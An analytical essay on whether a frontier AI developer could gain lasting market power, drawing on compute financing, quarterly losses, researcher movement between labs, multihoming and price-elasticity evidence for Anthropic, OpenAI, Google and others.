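These stakes give Anthropic's computing suppliers little formal control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold nonvoting shares. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board.

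The ownership stakes also do little to discourage competition. Suppose a customer worth $100 in profit moves from Claude to Gemini. Google gains the $100 and loses at most $15 through its shares in Anthropic. If Google also loses $20 it had earned by renting Anthropic the chips that served this customer, it still gains at least $65 overall. A cloud provider with a small stake in an AI developer has a reason to keep that developer in business, but a stronger reason to win its customers.

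Companies that rent computing power to AI developers have more influence over them through financing than through renting. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in certain compute agreements. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and offers up to $15 billion, released in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity.

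Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover rent on chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash, so it compounds. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Much of the loan returns to the suppliers as rent, so it is less useful than cash for reducing Anthropic's dependence on them.

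Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence through Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease dedicated data centres that partners build and manage. The leases it has begun to sign cost $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic would still rent data centres, but more often from companies that do not sell models.

### Commitments and losses

Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November 2026 lists about $895 billion of future commitments, most of them for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the total.

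Anthropic may not pay all of it, because $213.8 billion is in arrangements that one side can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That leaves about $682 billion. The total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

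The payments due soon are a better test of whether Anthropic can afford its plans. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts them at $70 billion over 12 months, slightly more than four times third-quarter revenue. In that quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. If the whole $70 billion is for compute, Anthropic needs about $120 billion in revenue over the year to keep that ratio. That would require revenue to grow about 24% each quarter, half the 47% growth in the third quarter. Anthropic can therefore afford its commitments if growth halves, but they would become a serious burden if growth stopped.

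Anthropic's cash would give it time. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale.

Anthropic's shortage of long-term capacity was also expensive in the third quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and also to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. In the second quarter it spent only 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, its third-quarter compute bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower, and it would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

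So the leading seller of models earned more from its customers and lost part of the gain to its suppliers.

OpenAI's losses are much larger. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that revenue grew faster than the loss, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

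OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss is an adjusted figure that leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Including that pay brings the loss to $13.5 billion, against $567 million for Anthropic, which is consistent with Pejic's statement that OpenAI lost 24 times as much. Anthropic's adjusted result, which also leaves out the donation charges, was a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The two companies may adjust their figures differently, but no plausible difference would explain a gap of $13 billion in one quarter.

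### What model development earns back

Both companies spend heavily now, hoping that later sales will repay them. Menlo Ventures estimates that each dollar spent on developing models in 2026 generates $1.70 of revenue.

After a dollar of development, 70 cents of the $1.70 in revenue remain to pay for everything else, including running the models for customers. Developers therefore break even only if those other costs take no more than about 41% of revenue.

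The estimate also covers the whole industry. If its revenue figure is Menlo's full $176.8 billion of enterprise spending, it implies development costs of about $104 billion. Frontier developers receive 69% of that spending, or about $1.17 for each dollar of development costs if they paid for all the development. Consumer subscriptions would add to this, since Menlo counts only enterprises. The estimate supports the view that model development can pay for itself, but it is little help in judging which developer will recover its costs.

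### Access to new capital

A developer that loses money depends on investors, so unequal access to capital could remove a competitor whose models are just as good. Anthropic now has a clear advantage over OpenAI in access to capital. Its listing in November, together with a private sale of shares, raised $107 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion many had expected. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but it has not yet sold shares to the public.

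Pejic argues that Anthropic's moderate reception makes an OpenAI listing harder, because investors can compare the two companies' accounts. He expects a valuation well below the $1.25 trillion that OpenAI most recently sought from private investors. At a lower valuation, a company must sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount. Raising $100 billion means selling 6.7% of a company worth $1.5 trillion after the sale, but 13.3% of one worth $750 billion.

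OpenAI has also damaged its credibility with investors. Landymore notes that in October the company reported revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

Epoch reports that OpenAI, despite its losses, committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic spent in the third quarter. OpenAI's losses would be evidence of a lasting advantage for Anthropic only if OpenAI cut that budget or failed to raise money for the next one.

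Google's position is stronger than either's, because it pays for its models with money from its other businesses. But even large companies face limits on spending. Parekh (2026), in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI*, reports that Google lost about half a trillion dollars of market value in October over its spending, and that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus $42.4 billion.

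### China's compute gap

Chinese developers build many of the best open-weight models, but Chinese companies own little compute. At the end of 2025 they owned about a million H100-equivalents combined, less than Anthropic alone used. This estimate excludes smuggled chips. Mantell and Stewart look at where compute is located rather than who owns it, and put about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States.

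Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows the gap at a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units in satellite images and used the amount of heat they could remove to work out how much power the buildings' computers could use. They also estimated which chips Huawei had available when each building opened. The three buildings in operation probably hold 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

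Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, which puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory holds Huawei back. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but over the same period Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at about 100 times Huawei's.

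The shortage makes it unlikely that a Chinese developer will serve the world's customers from Chinese data centres in the next few years. But it does less to protect an American leader's prices, because American cloud companies can download Chinese open-weight models and run them on Nvidia chips.

### Signs of lasting control

**A rising share of new compute.** New capacity matters more than old because the total grows so fast. Mantell and Stewart report that quarterly additions grow about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues and old chips stay in use, last year's total is 40% of this year's, and:

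share next year = 0.4 × share now + 0.6 × share of new compute

Anthropic used about 6% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. To use half by the end of 2027, it would have to take about 58% of the compute added in each of the two years. A rival can also recover quickly, since a developer that starts with nothing and takes 20% of new compute has 12% of the total after one year.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take half of new compute by the end of 2027 and to control most of the world's available compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Taking half of new compute can't give them a majority of the total unless they started with one, so Patel's forecast requires their share of new compute to rise above half in 2028. Even then, the forecast describes two rivals of similar size, and a monopoly would require one to pull far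 ahead of the other.

**Exclusive supply contracts.** Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $17 billion a year, about 16% of Google's cloud revenue at the third-quarter rate in Synergy's figures. The equivalent share for Amazon is about 6%. Both shares would be higher for AI chips alone, but both companies have plenty left to sell to others. It would be more worrying if either agreed not to serve Anthropic's rivals.

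A credit squeeze would hurt OpenAI first because of its losses, but it could also hurt Anthropic's suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors notes that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitments end if one supplier, the cloud company Lambda, fails to secure a lease on its data centre. Google would probably gain the most if its rivals were cut off from finance, because it owns its chips and has other income.

The most informative event would be OpenAI giving up data-centre contracts for lack of money. If Anthropic took over that capacity, it would gain compute and lose its closest competitor. If Google, Microsoft or Meta took it, Anthropic would face rivals with more chips than before.

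## Measuring where researchers work and move

A developer with enough chips and money still needs people who know how to train a frontier model, and few people do. Talent concentration is the extent to which those people work for one company. Researchers who leave the leading developer can take its methods to a rival, but a leader that attracts more researchers than it loses can pull further ahead.

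Analysts measure talent concentration in three ways:

- the share of top researchers who work for each developer
- retention, the percentage of people hired in a given period who still work there one or two years later
- the flow ratio, the number of people who move from one company to another divided by the number who move the other way

A flow ratio can mislead when the developers differ in size. Suppose developer A has 1,000 researchers and developer B has 5,000. In one year, 40 researchers move from B to A and five move from A to B, so the ratio is 8 to 1 in A's favour. But only 0.8% of B's researchers left for A and 0.5% of A's left for B, so a researcher at B was only 1.6 times as likely to move to A as a researcher at A was to move to B.

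The most widely quoted ratios of moves between Anthropic and its rivals come from the 2025 talent report by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. Fortune (2025) reported ratios of 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour against OpenAI and almost 11 to 1 against Google DeepMind, and described OpenAI's engineers as eight times more likely to make the move. SignalFire was more careful, saying in a passage quoted in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* that part of the imbalance was expected, because Anthropic was the hot new start-up and DeepMind had a larger, long-serving team.

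### Arrivals, departures and retention

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the newest figures, which come from the British company Zeki Data. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It compares all arrivals at a company with all departures, so its ratios cover more than moves between two rivals. The retention figures come from SignalFire and cover employees hired between 2021 and early 2023.

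| Developer | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

A fast-growing company has a high ratio of arrivals to departures even if its staff leave at the normal rate. Dividing the growth rate by the ratio minus one removes that effect and gives departures as a share of the staff at the start of the year. The result is about 7% for Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). These figures are rough, because the growth rates probably cover several years and the ratios only one, but they suggest that growth explains only a small part of Anthropic's advantage.

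DeepMind's ratio was about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has weakened a lot, though it still hires more people than it loses. Nolan reports a net loss in language models and multimodal systems, because 19.2% of the people who left in the past 12 months specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind lost about 19 of these specialists for every 100 departures and gained about 31 from the 200 arrivals. The number of specialists therefore probably rose, even though DeepMind's staff became less specialised in language models.

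Anthropic's early staff left at a lower rate than OpenAI's, but not an unusually low rate for the industry. According to SignalFire, Anthropic kept 80% of new employees for two years, which means it lost about 11% a year, compared with about 18% at OpenAI. SignalFire (2026) puts yearly attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%, although that figure probably includes many long-serving employees who rarely leave.

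The figures are also old, and SignalFire's 2026 report does not update them. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Fewer than a fifth of its staff on that date can have been there for two years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been there for about nine months. This is plausible because growth at that rate doubles the staff every eight and a half months.

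SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI, is the hardest to assess. SignalFire includes it in a group of six AI developers but gives no separate figures for it. 商傳媒's *AI人才戰激烈 專家：Anthropic成美國最難挖角科技公司* (2026) reports that the recruiter Jc Christian ranks xAI third among the US technology companies that are hardest to hire from, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Palantir and DeepMind. The ranking accompanies a study of engineers who install AI systems at customers' offices, so it is weak evidence about researchers. However, Haranas's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) lists an xAI co-founder among Anthropic's recruits.

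### Shares of researchers

An analyst who wants to measure shares of top researchers must first decide who counts as one. One method is to take everyone named on an important paper and find out where they work now. Zeki did this for the paper on AlphaFold2, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, and found that 13 of the paper's 29 named authors had left the company. This method is objective, but a list of authors soon goes out of date, and the researchers on that paper are not necessarily the people who matter most for language models.

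Shares of new hires are easier to obtain. In 2022–23, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49%. By 2025–26 it was only 18.6%. Zeki names Anthropic and the French developer Mistral as the main beneficiaries.

Total staff numbers are a poor substitute for data on researchers. Epoch AI collects them but warns that companies don't measure them consistently. They also include many people who do no research. SignalFire found that human resources, finance and legal staff make up 16.6% of employees at the six AI developers it studied, and Epoch AI found that sales is the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline talent figure in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. This could shrink the pool from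 which all American developers hire, but it does not show which of them is ahead.

### Meta's hiring campaign of 2025

In summer 2025 Meta tried to reach the frontier by hiring researchers from other developers. It set up a new unit called Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers to researchers personally, according to OODA Loop. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automatically compiled list of publicly reported moves between seven developers, includes 41 moves up to late August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, 13 of them in June 2025. A slightly later version, Keenable's *Meta pulled 22 researchers in 2025* (2026), counts 23 moves to Meta, including 15 directly from OpenAI in 2025. The totals differ slightly because the lists rely on press reports, and both leave out moves that were not reported.

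Meta released a frontier model, Muse Wonder, about 15 months after the campaign began. The new researchers and Meta's large supply of compute probably both helped, but Meta still has little influence in the market. Even in 2025, the year of the campaign, Meta had a lower ratio of arrivals to departures (three to one) than OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI's record suggests that losing well-known researchers does limited damage. From the start of the campaign until June 2026, OpenAI ranked first on Epoch's capabilities index for all but 23 days.

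Meta's recruiting campaign seems to have continued into 2026, although only one of the moves to Meta in Keenable's list took place that year. In Zeki's broader data, 21% of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026 went to Meta, compared with 25% who went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Famous researchers may have stopped joining Meta while less famous ones continued to.

### Pay, mission and trust

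Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said employees were staying anyway. Anthropic's own staff costs are now more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, and most of the increase in the first half of 2026 was in shares.

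*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei asks people who join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that a rival that hears the same reason five times sets up a team to do the same thing. If he is right, a recruiting advantage based on good practices will not last, because rivals will copy them.

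It is hard to tell whether people work at Anthropic for its mission or for the money, because the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the November listing. Amodei has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

Resignations are better evidence that mission and trust matter. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its reputation on safety and resigned in September. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quotes Coxon's warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, also left about then. In December, 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立* (2026) gave Zarkesh's reasons, including that people at the company found it easy to justify relaxing safety standards to stay ahead,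 and hard to win approval for anything that might put it behind. Zarkesh also described an unspoken habit of thinking the worst of rivals, especially OpenAI.

Both left before the listing, though they may have kept shares they had already earned. Two resignations are too few to noticeably change the flow figures of a company with 5,300 employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes leading researchers at OpenAI as well as Anthropic organising against their employers' policies. But the resignations show that a reputation for safety, which helped Anthropic to recruit, also gives people a reason to leave if they stop believing in it.

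When researchers leave the leading developer, the effect on competition depends on where they go. One who leaves to campaign for slower development weakens the leader without strengthening a rival.

### How departures spread knowledge

Seven employees left OpenAI, then a leading developer, to found Anthropic in 2021. They did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with the technology, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. About four years later, enterprises were spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's. A flow ratio would have counted the founders as just seven departures among many, so an analyst should look at who leaves as well as how many.

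Researchers know things that developers do not publish, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a long training run stable. The less a developer publishes, the more valuable this knowledge is to a rival. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, points out that DeepMind's talent figures worsened at about the same time, and suggests a link because some researchers had joined in order to publish. The two may be unrelated, but a developer that restricts publication risks losing the researchers who know its methods.

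Several researchers have recently left DeepMind for its main competitors. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the development of Gemini, left for OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the Character.AI team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days later, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed.

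Others start companies. In August, four senior researchers left Google to found Discovery Loop, including Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Anthropic showed that such companies can overtake an established leader, but rivals can also poach their staff. Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, left on 27 July and was reported two days later to be taking charge of OpenAI's research on AI systems that improve themselves.

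Employers can slow the spread of knowledge with contracts that temporarily bar people from joining a competitor, and Fortune mentioned strict ones in 2025. Since late 2025, rivals have usually matched each new leading model within about four months, so what a researcher knows could lose much of its value during even a short ban.

Zeki's ratios are the best evidence that talent could lengthen Anthropic's lead. For every 100 researchers and engineers who joined Anthropic in 2025, fewer than five left, compared with about 18 at OpenAI. Anthropic therefore gains far more knowledge from its rivals than it loses to them. Its capability lead has not grown yet, however. The ratios would be stronger evidence for a lasting monopoly if that lead grew and if Anthropic still hired far more people than it lost after employees could sell their shares.

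### Do head counts still matter?

AI systems now do much of the work that researchers used to do, so headcounts are harder to interpret. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, an internal study, that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Junior technical positions also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring. Employees' attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

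An hour of an agent's work is not worth the same as an hour of a researcher's, so Anthropic's workforce is not in effect seven times larger. But two developers with equal numbers of researchers could now do very different amounts of research if one had more compute for agents, and their total head counts would not measure that difference.

The people who choose experiments and judge results may matter more than before. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers were emphasizing autonomy and judgment more than technical expertise. OpenAI's quick recruitment of Weng fits this pattern. An analyst should therefore give the most weight to senior researchers' moves and count junior staff separately.

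Automation could also weaken the main way knowledge spreads. If Anthropic succeeds in automating AI research, a departing researcher will take a smaller part of what the company can do, because the agents and chips stay behind. But a start-up with good agents might need far fewer people to rebuild what its founders had worked on. Which effect is larger will depend on whether the leader sells its best agents to everyone or keeps them for its own research.

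## Testing whether customers can switch and the leader can raise prices

A developer with more than half of a market still can't charge much above the competitive price if its customers can leave quickly and cheaply. In the invented example at the start, the leader had to reverse a price rise because 30 of its 100 units of sales went to rivals. Four kinds of evidence show whether a real developer has the same weakness:

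- whether its customers already buy from a rival as well
- whether they move when a rival releases a new model
- how much less they buy when the price goes up
- whether the developer keeps its profit margin when competitors cut their prices

A lasting monopoly would need customers who stay because leaving is expensive, since they may keep paying for a model that has fallen behind. Customers who stay because Claude is better will leave when another model overtakes it.

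### Paying two developers at once

A customer that multihomes already has a contract and trained staff with a second supplier, so it can move work there at short notice. Kharazian's figures for October 2026 give a minimum for how common this is among US businesses. Add the shares that pay Anthropic and OpenAI, then subtract the share that pays for any AI:

share paying both ≥ 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6%

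This is a minimum because it assumes that every business with an AI supplier pays Anthropic or OpenAI. Each business that pays only Google, for example, raises the true overlap. The maximum is 40.6%, if all of OpenAI's customers also pay Anthropic. So between 64% and 91% of Anthropic's customers pay OpenAI too.

The true figure is probably well above the minimum. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reported that 16% of businesses paid both developers in January 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. The formula gives a minimum of only 8.6% for that month, based on adoption rates of 19.5%, 35.9% and 46.8%. In January, 7.4% of businesses paid for AI but paid neither leader. If the same share did so in October, about 36% of businesses paid both.

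Ramp explained Anthropic's growth by noting that about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, so most had added a second supplier and kept the first. Ramp also found that each developer lost about 4% of its customers a month, and concluded that OpenAI's customers were not leaving for Anthropic. The cancellation rate is weaker evidence than the overlap. Four percent of OpenAI's customers is about 1.5% of all businesses, and Anthropic's adoption rose by 2.8 percentage points that month, so former OpenAI customers could have provided about half of the increase.

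Ramp also considered whether businesses were trying out two suppliers and would eventually choose one. If so, the share paying both would shrink, but it has not yet. Of the businesses that paid at least one of the two developers, 41% paid both in January. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) put the share at 52% in May, and in October it was at least 50%.

Ramp's figures on switching are harder to use. The May article reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers switched from another AI supplier, and Ramp's (2026) page about Anthropic gives a "competitor switch rate" of 67% for April without defining the term. But the overlap in May implies that about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI, so many of the "switchers" must have kept their old supplier or come from one other than OpenAI.

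### How much the second supplier gets

Demirer and colleagues found much less multihoming in their data on firms that use Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms calling more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most firms that used several models gave more than 90% of their use to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation with the others.

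Ramp counts every supplier a firm pays, however small the payment. The Azure data count the models a firm uses on one company's cloud, where nearly all the widely used closed models were OpenAI's. A firm that calls GPT-4o through Azure and buys Claude Code from Anthropic therefore has two suppliers in Ramp's data but one model in Azure's, while a firm that uses two OpenAI models through Azure has one supplier and two models. The Azure data also end 16 months before Ramp's October figures, and multihoming grew quickly in that time.

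Both findings could be true even without these differences. A firm can pay two developers and still give almost all of its work to one. It can also use a different supplier for each department. Ramp notes that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another, so Anthropic could be the engineers' only supplier even though the company also pays OpenAI. The most useful figure would be the share of spending on each type of work that goes to a second supplier, but neither source measures it.

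Some evidence suggests that AI developers compete for the same work. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that Cline and Roo Code, two popular coding apps on OpenRouter, each used several models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. The data cover whole apps, so individual programmers may still have used only one model each.

Firms that use open-weight models also mostly keep their main suppliers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) looked at businesses that pay for platforms offering hundreds of models, many of them open. In June, 5.8% of businesses with any AI spending used such a platform. Of these, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times the median for all businesses that pay for AI. The businesses that can most easily switch away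 from the leading developers' models are therefore fairly heavy users, but so far they have added suppliers rather than replaced them.

### What happens when a rival releases a model

Fradkin followed daily token use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, around the release of three models. For each, Fradkin chose several existing models likely to compete with it. If the new model took users from them, their token use should have fallen as its own rose.

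Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than any model Fradkin compared it with, yet none of those models lost use at the same time. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly without an obvious effect on rivals, although the version Fradkin could observe was free and limited each customer's use.

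Demirer and colleagues later found similar patterns with the same method. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the best coding model at the time, continued on its previous trend after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 with the help of a free offer in Roo Code.

These results help explain how leadership on OpenRouter could change so often without customers abandoning the leader. Suppose a leader sells 100 of the 200 units in a market, and a rival's new model adds 50 units of new use. The leader's share falls from 50% to 40% even though it has lost no customers, and its power over those customers may be the same.

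The method could miss a loss if another event happened at the time of the release, and use that looks new on OpenRouter could have come from customers who previously bought directly from a developer.

Fradkin was puzzled that customers stayed with Claude when switching seemed easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%), yet programmers used it more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, that customers may have liked the brand, or that Claude may have worked better with particular coding tools. Only the fit with coding tools would be a switching cost, and a rival could remove much of it by adapting its models to those tools.

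More recent comments describe customers as much less loyal. Kharazian told Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, that business spending on AI is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars can move between suppliers when a new model comes out. But Ramp's October data show no such movement. Spending on Anthropic's tokens grew 0.5% in the month after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, though customers may already have moved in September.

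### How buyers respond to a higher price

Demirer and colleagues estimated price elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11 by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, because this keeps the model's quality constant.

They could not do the same for closed models, whose prices rarely change. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations and open models in 10.5%. The estimates therefore do not show how many customers would leave if Anthropic raised the price of Claude, but they support the earlier conclusion that a single owner of all the frontier models could profitably charge more. Demirer and colleagues expect demand for AI as a whole to be much less sensitive to price than demand for one host, because a customer who leaves a host can usually buy the same model from another.

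*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimated how customers move between developers, using data on 53 models over 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices hardly changed, so Lisk grouped each developer's models, such as its flagship or cheap ones, and used changes in each group's average price.

Lisk's main estimate of elasticity is 0.78, which means a 10% price rise reduces a group's sales by about 7% and increases its revenue by 2%. The result depends on how large Lisk assumes the whole market to be, because OpenRouter handles only part of it. If the assumed market is smaller, the elasticity is 1.10 and the same price rise reduces revenue by 1%. Profit would rise in both cases, because the developer would have fewer tokens to serve.

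Lisk also found that customers rarely switch between closed and open-weight models. When a product's price rises by 10%, use of another product of the same type grows by about 1.3% on average, while use of one of the other type grows by less than 0.1%. This gap stays large under the different assumptions Lisk tested. The competition that limits Anthropic's prices therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, at least among these customers.

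If Anthropic's long-run elasticities were this low, it would be charging surprisingly little. A seller maximizing profit from today's customers sets its margin, as a fraction of the price, at 1 divided by the elasticity. An elasticity of 1.1 would justify a 91% margin, and at 0.78 any price rise would increase profit. Developers probably charge less because customers leave gradually after a price rise, or because the developers accept lower profits now in order to grow. Lisk's average price for a group also falls when customers choose a cheaper model in that group, which makes the response to a true price change harder to measure.

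### Why OpenRouter overstates mobility

Customers on OpenRouter can try a rival's model without signing a new contract or connecting to another API. They can also let OpenRouter choose the host automatically, partly by price, so OpenRouter's software accounts for some of the price response that Demirer and colleagues measured.

Before a bank that uses Claude to review contracts can switch to another model, its lawyers have to approve the new supplier's terms, its security staff have to check where the data go, and its engineers have to test the new model on old cases. The young app companies that are common on OpenRouter have few of these obligations. OpenRouter's data do not include people who use ChatGPT through its own app.

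When customers on OpenRouter switch models, customers elsewhere will probably do the same more slowly. Evidence that OpenRouter customers stay with Claude even though leaving is easy is more likely to apply to large companies too. Fradkin's evidence that rivals' releases took few users from Claude is of this kind, but it dates from early 2025, before OpenAI's Codex became a strong alternative.

### Falling prices and rising bills

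Several measures show prices falling fast.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OECD index, adjusted for quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | down nearly 80% |
| Silicon Data's average price per million tokens | late May to October 2026 | from $2.07 to under $1, down 54% |
| Ramp's average price for OpenAI and Anthropic | late February to October 2026 | down 48% from $1.22 |
| Ramp's average price, latest month | October 2026 | down 21% |

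The OECD's index is the best of these for judging competition because it compares models of similar quality. The other figures average what customers paid, and an average can fall without any developer cutting its price. If a firm buys half its tokens at $2 per million and half at $0.40, it pays $1.20 per million on average. If it moves to 30% expensive tokens and 70% cheap ones, the average falls 27% to $0.88. Phillips also points to cached tokens, which are parts of a long task that the developer stores and charges less to reuse. Agents use many cached tokens.

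Developers have also cut their own prices. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6 and that Anthropic made large price cuts to Opus 5.5. It adds that, according to Anthropic's filing, price cuts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. If that figure is for the third quarter, it equals 3.5% of the quarter's revenue.

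The October data suggest that lower prices brought developers little extra revenue. The average price fell by 21% while token spending barely grew at either company, so customers bought roughly 28% more tokens for about the same money. A single owner of both companies would have had reason to keep the old price, since it could have collected similar revenue while running fewer chips. Competition is the most likely reason prices fell, although cheaper computing would lead even a monopolist to cut prices somewhat.

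Anthropic's dealings with large customers look more like pricing power. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought. If a company bought $10 million of tokens in advance at 20% off, used them up by September and then had to pay the list price, it would pay 25% more per token for the rest of the year, when its staff already depended on the product.

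The Information also reported that OpenAI responded more flexibly. Customers' token spending grew faster at OpenAI in October, which is consistent with some of them accepting its offers, but Anthropic gained more new paying firms that month. Anthropic may also have refused discounts because it was short of compute and could have lost money on discounted tokens.

Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* describes an earlier period when Anthropic charged more than OpenAI for roughly equal performance and still had more demand than it could supply. This is good evidence that customers preferred Claude but weaker evidence of lasting market power, because a seller that has run out of capacity can charge a high price until it or its rivals add more.

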